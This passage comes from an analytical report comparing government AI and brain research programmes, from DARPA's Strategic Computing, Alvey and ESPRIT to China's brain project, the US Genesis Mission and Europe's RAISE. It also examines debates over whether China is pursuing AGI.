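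Cooper linked Kahn's ideas to President Reagan's defence build-up and to congressional worries about Japan. A draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat, but still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". The summary of *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan DARPA published that October, doesn't mention Japan. It argues that existing computers could not adapt to an enemy's unexpected tactics. Ray interprets the Japanese announcement as a chance for supporters to win more money for agencies that already existed, and the changing drafts support him. Worries about Japan helped to win support for the programme, but Kahn and Cooper had their own reasons for wanting it.

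The October plan put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, starting with $50 million in the 1984 budget year. It proposed an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to assist Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier. Companies would build these applications, and universities would do much of the most advanced AI research. Kahn's May draft had also made bold technical forecasts, including that machines with a few tens of processors would give way to one with 1,000 by 1987. ICOT stopped at 256 processors in 1992.

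DARPA never combined the parts into the intelligent machine it had promised. Roland and Shiman trace part of the failure to the compromise between Kahn and Cooper. The plan included both a pyramid of technologies, with uses emerging at the top, and a timetable for reaching uses chosen in advance. Managers who followed the pyramid would fund different work from those who followed the timetable. *Computer technology*, John Alic's review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes their finding that DARPA tried at least eight management schemes. A new head of the computing office cut AI funding sharply after 1987, and from about 1990 the programme merged into a wider federal effort on supercomputers and networks.

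Alic nevertheless considers it misleading to call the programme a failure, because military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. The vehicle project laid some of the groundwork for driverless cars. The programme also paid for parallel computers, though the best-known manufacturer, Thinking Machines, sold 90% of its machines to federal agencies or defence contractors and later went bankrupt. Alic's more serious complaint is that the book omits how much DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the new money. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the progress was due to the extra $1 billion.

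### Alvey and ESPRIT in Europe

Britain first considered working with Japan. Japanese officials had little need of British hardware but were interested in British university research on AI. The AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly compared working with Japan to cooperating with a vacuum cleaner. The British government started its own effort, the Alvey Programme, in 1983, partly out of fear that knowledge would flow only to Japan.

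Alvey cost £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the state and the rest from companies. The industry and defence ministries and the science research council sponsored about 200 joint projects between firms and universities. Alvey's designers thought they were copying Japan, but they expected partners to share far more knowledge than Japanese firms ever had. All the partners in a project had to agree who would own the results before it received public money, and many projects lost a lot of time over the wording.

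The official evaluators found that Alvey had met many research targets and built lasting links between companies and universities, but they were disappointed by its effect on competitiveness. British firms lost market share during the programme, and major ones passed into foreign ownership. The industry might have declined faster without Alvey, so these losses are weaker evidence against it than they seem. But some of the problems did come from the programme's design. A company that wanted to change direction needed the consent of its partners and the government, and several firms had poor connections between their laboratories and their factories.

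ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, was larger. The European Commission's *The Scientific and Technical Strategy of the Community* (1985) gives ESPRIT's budget as 750 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro. According to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, the Commission drafted a work programme each year and invited bids, and the Community normally paid half the cost. Every project needed at least two independent industrial partners from different member states.

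ESPRIT is hard to judge by AI goals because it had few. It covered chips, software, factory automation and office systems, and did not promise a thinking machine. By 1986 an independent review board had reported that the programme was well on the way to its original objectives. Ray criticises it for having no formal means of connecting research with users' needs. The Commission later accepted a similar point, and CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE* records its view that European research needed to be driven more by demand.

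ESPRIT left behind a habit of working across borders. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits the Japanese project with making joint research the normal way for European governments to fund computing. He adds that his own university, University College London, had come to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven wrote his assessment for ICOT, which had a stake in its conclusions, but the Alvey evaluators reported similar new links between industry and universities.

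By 1984, governments were reacting to one another as well as to Japan, and each government's response became an argument for the next. In a House of Commons debate on ESPRIT that March, recorded in Hansard (1984), a speaker pointed to West Germany's new programme, announced the week before, and to American companies and the Pentagon organising against Japan.

Better management would probably not have produced the promised machines. The AI parts of these programmes relied heavily on hand-written rules, while today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which the computers of the 1980s were far too slow to process. The managers can fairly be blamed for promising dates, and MITI for keeping to a design after better options had appeared.

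### China: one plan, many funders

China's 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. Its ambition resembles that of the Fifth Generation project, but China has no single laboratory like ICOT. The State Council set the overall goal, and RAND summarises the economic side of it as a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Ministries, provinces and cities turn the goal into projects, and most also spend their own money.

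The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the research. In 2017 it chose companies to lead national platforms in particular fields: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The companies gained official status and a public task but still paid for most of their own research. Provinces and cities write their own AI plans, run pilot zones where firms can try out new uses, and set up laboratories. If one city's project fails, another may succeed, so a single bad choice does less harm than it did under MITI. However, many cities back the same fashionable technology and duplicate each other's work.

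Two of the best-known institutes are in Beijing. One, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government, and brings together researchers from leading universities and companies. RAND lists BAAI's WuDao as the public sector's example of a foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. BAAI released the second version in 2021, before ChatGPT made such models famous. Private firms have since taken over most foundation model work in China, and RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to them.

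The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is more closely tied to the scientific programme of one person, Song-Chun Zhu, who founded it in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. He argues that intelligence should come from learning a lot from little data, as a child does, and doubts that ever larger language models will achieve this. Such an institute can pursue an idea that the market ignores, but it needs its public backers to keep believing in the idea and in its director.

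RAND describes China's national computing network as an attempt to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, so that a developer in a crowded coastal city could use machines elsewhere. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, leads the work, which includes moving computing to western regions where land and electricity are cheaper. Pooling doesn't make up for the shortage of good chips under US export controls, and RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by June 2025.

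From 1985 Japan's SIGMA project, run by MITI with 194 organisations taking part, spent 25 billion yen of government and industry money on standard tools for writing software. Sales were negligible because the tools were no better than what firms could already buy. In a comparable effort, the Chinese government now encourages developers to use Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, software for building AI models that has far fewer users than its American rivals. Japanese firms lost little by ignoring SIGMA, but Chinese firms may lose access to American chips at any time, so an inferior domestic alternative can be worth having as insurance.

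Under the 2026–30 five-year plan, according to Business Standard, the government will expand its "AI Plus" programme, which spreads AI through industry and science, and will encourage AI agents, robots, and systems that handle images and sound as well as text. It will also explore routes to AGI. Officials want leading technology companies to join national research projects and form consortia. Ray's history suggests that this will work only if the companies expect useful results and can keep their commercial secrets. Otherwise, they may take part in name only, as NEC did.

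Chinese officials seem to have noticed the problem of fixed targets. Ma (2026), in *China steps up frontier science push with new program and broader research*, reports that a programme led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences will try out a different kind of review, with fewer preset targets, less interference and more room to fail. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, and describes plans rather than results. The first ten projects are mostly in subjects such as dark matter and synthetic cells, so it will take time to learn whether the same freedom would help AI.

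For most Chinese programmes, the bodies that set the goals are also the main reviewers of progress. A ministry can stop a project, a city can withdraw from an institute, and planners can drop a subject from the next five-year plan. Company research is harder to end this way, because firms can continue with their own money as long as regulators allow it.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Business Standard lists biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, space, quantum science and semiconductors among the mission's priorities. The programme is therefore meant to use advanced AI, whereas Strategic Computing tried to create it.

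The order put the Secretary of Energy in charge because the Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and many of the country's most powerful scientific computers. The department is to connect the laboratories' computers and data with AI models and automated laboratories. It had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the system on one of them. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies, and the department reports to the White House every year.

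In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such memoranda state an intention to cooperate and don't normally commit either side to pay. The national laboratories are the natural recipients of the public money, while the companies can offer models and chips and may gain customers, scientific problems to work on and possibly access to data. ICOT's companies lost interest as its research moved away from their products, and the Genesis partners, which also have their own priorities, could do the same.

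The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission couldn't appropriate money, and it made the work subject to available funds. In July 2025, four months before the launch, Congress had already given the Department of Energy $150 million for scientific data and AI models. In December, the department announced over $320 million of AI investments under the Genesis name, too soon for the money to have been appropriated in response to the order. The mission's later funding depends on the annual energy and water appropriations bill. Anyone adding up its cost will have to separate new money from laboratory work that Congress was already paying for, a comparison that Alic found missing from the history of Strategic Computing.

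The Genesis Mission is vulnerable to a change of government. A future president could revoke the executive order, and Congress could withhold funding or direct the laboratories to other work. Congress can also question officials in public and ask its auditors to investigate, which gives Genesis more outside scrutiny than a Chinese ministry programme is likely to face.

### Europe's AI factories and RAISE

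Europe's AI factories are centres that give start-ups, small companies and researchers access to supercomputers, data and technical help. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the European Union, national governments and industry, selected 19 of them between December 2024 and October 2025. Countries propose the sites and outside experts assess the bids. The EU and the participating countries share the cost, so a government that wants a factory has to commit its own money.

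RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer in purpose to Genesis. The European Commission started the pilot in November 2025 to bring together computing power, data, researchers and funding for AI in science. The pilot has no laboratory of its own and is funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which descends directly from the framework programme that included ESPRIT. As under ESPRIT, the Commission drafts the work programme and invites bids, and teams from several countries apply together.

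The European Court of Auditors can examine both schemes, and the EU's seven-year budget limits how long they can continue without a new decision. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so RAISE will need a place in the next budget, which member governments and the European Parliament have to agree on. This process makes sudden cancellation unlikely, but it makes a quick change of direction just as difficult. Ray found that even in the 1980s, distance and language made European joint projects more costly to run than national ones.

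### How far the comparison with the 1980s holds

Fear of a rival still helps to justify budgets. Trump's order described the United States as being in a race for global technological dominance, and Beijing justifies spending on domestic chips by pointing to American restrictions. Such fear can have little to do with the rival's actual strength. In 1985, when large programmes were already running on both sides of the Atlantic, Japan's ICOT had 50 researchers. Governments today can test many of their rivals' AI models, so China's competence in AI is much easier to observe than Japan's progress towards a thinking computer was. They still have to guess about secret military work and unreleased models.

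The largest difference is who pays for the most advanced work. Companies also spent heavily on computing in the 1980s, and in any year the Fifth Generation project cost less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research. But advanced AI had few commercial customers then, and DARPA was the largest single funder of American computer science. Strategic Computing's extra $1 billion would be worth perhaps $3 billion today. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about that much on capital investment every day and a half in 2026, far more than any state programme described here, though only part of it is for research.

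Company money may also be easier to redirect. Ray compares ICOT with two laboratories that companies set up in response to it, one in Texas and one in Munich. The Munich centre, owned by the British, French and German computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens, had about 50 researchers and received no government money at its start. It changed its research as circumstances changed, and the Texas laboratory reorganised in the late 1980s to produce results sooner, but ICOT could do neither. The comparison doesn't prove that companies are better at reaching distant goals, since the Munich centre chose more modest projects and neither laboratory produced machine intelligence.

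The shift from government to corporate funding matters most for stopping a race. When DARPA's managers lost faith in AI in the late 1980s, their funding cuts ended much of the American effort to build intelligent machines. Congress could also end the Genesis Mission by cutting its funding, but the mission's partner companies would go on training new models with their own money.

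## Case histories: the brain programmes of Europe, the United States and China

Researchers can try to build AI by studying the brain, the one system known to produce human intelligence, and copying what makes it work, rather than by writing rules by hand as the 1980s programmes did. The European Union and the United States both started large brain research programmes in 2013, and China approved one in 2016. Only the Chinese programme has brain-inspired research in its title, which makes it the most relevant of the three to the race for advanced AI. The other two are older, so they offer better evidence of what such programmes can achieve and how they go wrong.

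### Three different aims

Europe's Human Brain Project had the boldest aim. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said that within a decade it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells. Such a simulation starts from measurements of real nerve cells, including their shapes, electrical behaviour and connections. Researchers turn the measurements into equations, use statistical rules to fill in connections that nobody has measured, and run the model on a supercomputer. For a human brain, researchers would have to fill in nearly all the connections. Many neuroscientists thought the goal was far-fetched from the start.

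Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a 2023 *Nature* article, also lists more modest aims for the project, including tools and infrastructure for brain research and smaller projects in basic and clinical neuroscience. But Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". Japan's trade ministry had won its Fifth Generation budget with a similar promise, and critics later judged both programmes against those promises.

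The American BRAIN Initiative, led by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), develops tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain. It made no promise comparable to the European programme's. John Ngai, its director, has defended collecting data without a grand hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Such a programme can't miss its target as publicly as the European one did, but outsiders also have less to judge it by.

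Chinese scientists describe the aim of the China Brain Project as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing applies the results to brain disorders and the other to brain-inspired AI. Both applications are expected to draw on the basic research, though engineers can also build spiking networks or neuromorphic chips without new discoveries about the brain.

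Two earlier Chinese ventures have confusingly similar names. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, led a small "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University from about 2008. The project tried to build an artificial brain for a robot out of thousands of neural network modules. The "China Brain" that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed in 2015 was a national computing platform for AI and had little to do with neuroscience.

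### What the programmes cost

The Human Brain Project expected €1 billion and received €607 million. The project's own figures confirm the lower amount, but *Human Brain Project*, a page from EBRAINS, the organisation that runs its successor platform, says this includes partner contributions. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, about two-thirds of the total.

The BRAIN Initiative's awards through 2021 are commonly put at $2.4 billion. Its annual budget peaked at $680 million in fiscal 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, less than half the peak, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*.

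The 2025 cut resulted mainly from how Congress had structured the funding. The ordinary NIH part of the budget stayed at $230 million. The rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year in advance, and this part fell from $172 million to $91 million. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Congress reduced the account holding this money to the level in the Act, which took $280 million from brain research and precision medicine together. Of that, $81 million came from brain research and the rest from precision medicine.

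Congress appropriated $429 million for the BRAIN Initiative for fiscal 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Of the $108 million increase, $104 million was a scheduled rise in Cures Act money. Ordinary funding rose by only $4 million, according to *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

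The Cures Act money ends after fiscal 2026. If Congress then kept ordinary funding at $234 million and added nothing, the budget would fall by another 45%. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for the following year, twice the ordinary funding. They are therefore asking Congress to replace temporary money with permanent money, a harder request than the modest rise in the total suggests.

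Reports usually put the China Brain Project's budget for its first five years at 5 billion yuan. The official guide to its first call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), allocates 3.148 billion yuan of central government money (about $490 million at the time). It lists 59 research topics, nine of which were to receive two projects each, and provides for 86 smaller projects led by young scientists. Press accounts often report the 59 topics as 59 projects.

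The Human Brain Project received an average of about €61 million a year. China's five billion yuan over five years is about $155 million a year at the 2021 exchange rate, or $250 million at the OECD's purchasing power rate of 4 yuan to the dollar. The BRAIN Initiative had more than either programme even in 2025, its worst recent year for funding. This comparison probably understates China's effort, because the Chinese figure leaves out ordinary NSFC grants and the brain programmes of cities such as Shanghai and Beijing. But it does not suggest that China has outspent the United States on flagship brain programmes.

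### Who chose the research

NIH divides its BRAIN money among many separate grants. Scientists propose projects in response to published calls, outside reviewers score them, and NIH decides which to fund. A bad choice wastes one grant, and no director can steer the whole field towards a favourite theory. The drawback is that nobody has to make the results fit together.

Laboratories also competed for funding in each of the Human Brain Project's four phases. However, a three-person executive committee that included Markram could decide which kinds of research belonged in the project. In 2014 the committee cut a large part of the work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result. Markram attributes the conflict to a dispute over how to divide the funding among the project's branches.

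More than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the European Commission, arguing that the project was badly managed and had partly left its scientific course. They urged the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the second round of funding. The EU appointed a committee of independent specialists, which told the project to state its goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back into the core programme. In February 2015 the project's board of directors voted to replace the executive committee with a larger board.

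The protest worked partly because the Commission released the money in phases, so critics could press for changes before the next payment. Even so, the senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020, and Jorge Mejias, a neuroscientist who joined in 2019, says the early scepticism lingered.

In China, officials and their expert advisers define the topics before anyone applies. Applicants must cover everything in a topic and accept its numerical targets. One team had to find 6 to 10 key factors that determine how nerve cells become different types. Such targets are easy to check, but nobody can know in advance how many factors exist. The targets may therefore reward teams for choosing safe questions or counting generously. The ministry seems to have partly recognised the problem, since young scientists could apply for projects worth up to 5 million yuan each under many of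 the same topics without having to meet the targets.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the names of reviewers in *科技创新2030-“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目2021年度项目第一批视频答辩评审专家名单* (2021). The first panel had 17 members for four topics, including the origin of nerve cells and the mapping of genes across the human brain. Most were professors, researchers or hospital doctors, and two were accountants. These reviewers could choose between teams, but the programme's research topics were already set.

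China's main difficulty was getting started. The state approved the project in 2016, but the ministry didn't open the first call until September 2021. A university's copy of a consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南（征求意见稿）* (2022), shows that officials had planned a call for 2020. The draft lists the same five research areas as the final guide, so disagreement over the broad scope probably doesn't explain the last part of the delay. The delay left a programme that officially runs for 15 years with about nine years to spend its research money.

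The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) now runs the calls for proposals for China's brain science and brain-inspired research programme. Its *国家自然科学基金委员会关于发布“脑科学与类脑研究”国家科技重大专项2026年度项目申报指南的通知* (2026) opened applications in March 2026 for projects that must end by December 2030. NSFC will normally fund one project per topic. Experts who helped write the application guide can't apply, which reduces the risk that insiders design topics for themselves. Universities and companies can apply, and applicants can add money from local governments, firms or investors.

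Funding one project per topic avoids paying twice for the same work, but it makes each topic depend on one team's method. The more flexible 2021 rules allowed the ministry to fund two proposals if they scored about equally and took clearly different technical routes, then use a mid-term review to decide which to continue. That was probably better for research as uncertain as brain-inspired AI.

### What came out of them

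The Human Brain Project did not simulate a whole human brain. It came closest with partial models, including a map of one area of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. Its researchers also produced three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and identified six regions in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before.

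Some of this work has reached hospitals. A French trial that began in 2019 recruited 356 people in 11 hospitals to test whether mathematical models can make epilepsy surgery more successful. Researchers combine a patient's brain scans with a model to look for the place where seizures start, and surgeons can use the result to plan the operation. The method needs only a useful model of one person's seizures, not a simulation of every cell.

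The project combined many of its tools and data in EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists can study brain maps and run simulations. Even EBRAINS had trouble finding money. The European Commission rejected an application for €38 million in March 2023, six months before the parent project ended, and reopened the competition that June. EBRAINS later obtained a grant for 2024 to 2026. Large research tools need staff and computers for as long as scientists use them, but the ten-year programme had not secured long-term funding for either.

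The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications by researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. Of these, 370 appeared in the first two and a half years, compared with 1,209 in the last three and a half. The management crisis may have slowed the early work, but new programmes usually publish little in their first few years.

Scientists who worked on the project disagree about its value. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and project member, told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a German physicist who signed the open letter and left, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. By contrast, the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the project with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience. The Commission had funded the project, so its praise should be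 given somewhat less weight. Still, the achievements it lists are mostly maps, software and methods, and a project can produce good tools without the conceptual breakthrough Wolf expected.

BRAIN Initiative grants have also paid largely for tools and maps. They helped fund the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. An international team published the diagram in 2024. It covers far more of the brain than the partial fly map of 2020, but a fly has only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain.

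It is too early to judge the China Brain Project by its results, because projects from the 2021 call normally last five years and most are only now nearing their end. When they finish, reviewers will be able to check the numerical targets quickly, but it will take longer to see whether other scientists or companies use the findings.

### How much of the work was meant for AI

The 2021 guide for the first Chinese call describes its topics in enough detail to count those that are mainly about building AI software, chips or machines. The table gives that count and the total number of topics for each area.

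| Area | Topics | Mainly about building AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the brain produces cognition | 22 | 0 |
| Brain disorders | 7 | 0 |
| Brain-inspired computing and BCIs | 10 | 6 |
| Brain development in children | 3 | 0 |
| Research tools | 2 | 0 |
| Topics for young scientists | 15 | 2 |
| **Total** | **59** | **8** |

On this count, 14% of the topics concern AI, though one of the two for young scientists also covers BCIs. Adding the four main topics on BCIs raises the share to 20%. A looser definition could also count six topics whose aims include a brain-inspired model or ideas for machine learning as a by-product of other research, such as a study of how animals navigate. That would bring the total to 31%. The rest, more than two-thirds of the topics, concern neuroscience and medicine.

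AI's share of the projects was probably smaller than its share of the topics. Nine of the 44 main topics were guaranteed two projects each, and all nine are in the area of cognition. That makes at least 53 projects, of which six, or 11%, are about building AI.

The guide gives no budget for individual topics, so their funding can only be estimated roughly. If all 86 young scientists' projects received the maximum, they would cost 430 million yuan. Dividing the remaining 2.718 billion yuan equally among the other 53 projects gives about 51 million each, or roughly 310 million for the six on AI. The 16 young scientists' projects on brain-inspired computing and BCIs would add at most 80 million, bringing the total to about 390 million yuan, or 12% of the call.

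Equal division is a crude assumption. One dementia topic requires researchers to follow at least 6,000 patients for four years, which is likely to cost much more than designing an algorithm. Chip development is also expensive, so the estimate could be too high or too low. It is best read as a few hundred million yuan for AI, spread over five years and many teams.

In the same year, China's Ministry of Science and Technology opened a separate call under its "New Generation AI" programme. Its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) allots 534 million yuan to 21 tasks and requires most of the applied projects to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of central money. The brain call was almost six times as large, but the AI call probably spent more on AI. Counting the whole brain budget as AI spending would greatly exaggerate the role of brain-inspired AI in Chinese research.

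The six main AI topics cover two kinds of chip, spiking networks, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), autonomous machines and artificial hearing. None is about large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than a year before the call. Under the spiking network topic, a new network may perform up to 2% worse than a conventional one on at least two kinds of task, provided it uses clearly less power. That is a sensible engineering goal, but a programme aimed only at the most capable AI would be unlikely to accept it. The reinforcement learning topic is more ambitious and requires an open platform for developing and testing AGI.

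The 2026 call can't yet be compared on this point. NSFC's public notice gives no total budget, and the topics are in an annex that applicants read by logging in to a government website. The notice's numbering shows only that there are at least 32 topics. Some of the AI work also now falls under a separate science ministry call for brain-inspired chips and their basic software, announced in NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Projects on Brain-inspired Computing High-Performance Chips* (2025). A lower share of AI topics in the brain programme would therefore not prove that the state had lost interest in brain-inspired AI.

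No comparable count of topics exists for the other two programmes. The Human Brain Project planned from the beginning to develop computers modelled on the brain. Of the six technical platforms it launched in 2016, one was for neuromorphic computing and another was for robots with simulated brains, but the number of platforms doesn't show how much money each received. The project's members built chips and networks of both research and practical interest.

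NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative pays for AI mainly as a tool, for example to trace nerve fibres in microscope images. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, had a more direct interest in AI. Its MICrONS programme, funded separately from the NIH budgets above, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in the hope of finding better methods for machine learning. The United States has therefore also paid for brain research as a route to better AI, but through a specialised agency and not as one of the main purposes of its national brain programme.

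### State support for brain-computer interfaces

BCIs now rank higher among China's official priorities than the small number of topics in 2021 would suggest. On 28 September 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest state research organisation, announced its plan for 2026 to 2030. Inside BCI (2026), a trade news site, reports that the plan lists BCIs as one of six priority fields, alongside AI, integrated circuits, quantum technology, life sciences and nuclear fusion. The academy has published no budget, programme names or milestones for them, so it is unclear how much funding will follow.

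The academy's researchers have developed a BCI that is already in clinical testing. In March 2025 surgeons in Shanghai implanted it in a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident. After two to three weeks of training he could play Chinese chess and racing games by thought. One of the researchers, Zhao Zhengtuo, founded the company StairMed, which hopes to bring the technology to market around 2028. China's medical regulator admitted StairMed to its fast-track procedure for innovative devices in November 2025.

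A state institute developed the technology, and a company founded by one of its scientists will try to sell it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *China ramps up brain computer interface push* that China had approved a series of BCI devices that year and was giving start-ups generous subsidies to compete with Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. The government counts BCIs among six "industries of the future", and Ruberry links the urgency of the push to China's ageing population and the rise in neurological disease.

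The projects are mostly medical. The four main BCI topics in the 2021 call included devices to predict and interrupt epileptic seizures and to help people recover after a stroke. Another topic was flexible implants with at least 5,000 recording channels that would work for at least a year in an animal's brain. The team developing a wearable device had to obtain at least three medical device registrations, so the ministry wanted products as well as papers. Better recordings could eventually help scientists who model the brain, but none of these targets requires a more capable AI system.

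The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) also shares the cost of BCI research with industry. Its *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金民营企业创新发展联合基金（术理创新）项目指南的通告* (2026) describes a joint fund with Shuli, a private Shanghai company. Each project receives about 2.4 million yuan over four years, roughly a twentieth of the average estimated above for a main project in the 2021 brain call. The topics include using BCIs to restore movement after damage to the central nervous system and developing digital treatments for children with attention deficits. The foundation says the fund is meant to encourage private firms to spend more on basic research, but the topics also suit a company that wants clinical evidence for its products.

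## Policy documents: does China fund brain-inspired AI as a route to AGI?

The China Brain Project's first call for proposals probably gave only about 12% of its money to building AI. The Chinese state could still have large ambitions for AI, and analysts who read the same policy documents disagree about what those ambitions are. Some conclude that the state wants AGI and is pursuing it by several routes, including brain-inspired AI. Others conclude that it wants AI mainly for the economic benefits and isn't racing to AGI.

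### The two readings

CSET analysts Hannas and Chang argue in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* that China's interest in combining brain science with AI is older than its interest in AI as a separate field. They point out that China's 2006 long-term science plan already listed brain science and cognition among its top priorities, while the earliest ministry notice to mention AI dates from July 2015. The 2017 plan set the goal of a "first-mover advantage" in AI. They connect this phrase with the idea that a country with an early lead could use AI to build better AI until nobody else could compete. That is their inference, since the phrase is also ordinary business language.

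*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, argues against the view that China's AI strategy puts applications first. It traces the wording of official documents over eight years. In Johnson's account, AGI began as an implicit aim, spread through local programmes from 2020 and became an explicit national goal by 2025.

In *China’s AI Strategy*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, Rinehart (2025) argues that China is competing to spread AI through its economy, not to achieve AGI breakthroughs. He cites an account of the 2024 session of the national legislature, where most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economic problems. Some delegates had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. RAND likewise found that discussion in Beijing centred on industrial uses. In *China isn’t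 racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, former Google chief Eric Schmidt also thinks China puts near-term applications first.

CSET accepts that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, so the two sides disagree over whether the state also makes a serious effort to reach AGI. Both sides are also advising American policymakers, and each reads Beijing's intentions in a way that suits its advice. Hannas and Chang want Washington to monitor Chinese science more closely, while Rinehart wants it to pay more attention to practical uses of AI.

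Some of the disagreement comes from comparing governments with companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh compares China's national strategy with the aims of American firms, but Chinese firms have similar aims. DeepSeek's founder has told investors that he is pursuing AGI, and Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but it is better evidence of what Alibaba believes or wants investors to believe.

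### One term with several translations

The dispute centres on the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can therefore translate the whole term as "artificial general intelligence", "general AI" or "general-purpose AI", depending on the context.

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) prefer to translate the Chinese term as "general AI" rather than "artificial general intelligence". In the Chinese term, "general" describes the AI, whereas in the English phrase it describes the intelligence, which makes people think of a human mind. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the term to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, match or exceed human intelligence. Chinese writers can also copy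 the English word order (*rengong tongyong zhineng*), but they seldom do.

By that definition, general AI is a fairly modest goal, and today's language models have already gone a long way towards it. CSET's later reports set a higher standard. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. A Chinese document whose goal meets the 2022 definition may therefore be poor evidence that China is pursuing general AI in the 2025 sense.

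In some documents, the context suggests the more modest meaning, general-purpose AI. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", which implies that large models are already a form of general AI. Later that year Inner Mongolia and Anhui hosted competitions for *applications* of general AI, and the first drew more than 120 companies. Entrants needed technology that already existed, so the organisers presumably meant general-purpose AI.

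Johnson sometimes overlooks this ambiguity. In June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". He concludes from this that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry was distinguishing models used across many industries from models built for one, and it could have given the same instruction without any interest in human-level AI.

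Other uses fit the stronger meaning. The Beijing institute BIGAI, which both the city and the science ministry back, was founded to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The Beijing measures of May 2023 also contain a separate item on "exploring new paths" to general AI. Officials would not need new paths to something they already had, so the term here probably means something more advanced than the large models of the time. The same document can therefore support both translations.

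### What the national plans contain

In a passage that Johnson quotes, the State Council's 2017 plan uses the term once, when it lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among research topics. He takes this as proof that AGI was a target from the beginning, but he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI. Both statements can be true only if the 2017 phrase doesn't quite name AGI. A phrase about mathematical models in a list of research topics is weak evidence that AGI was a national goal.

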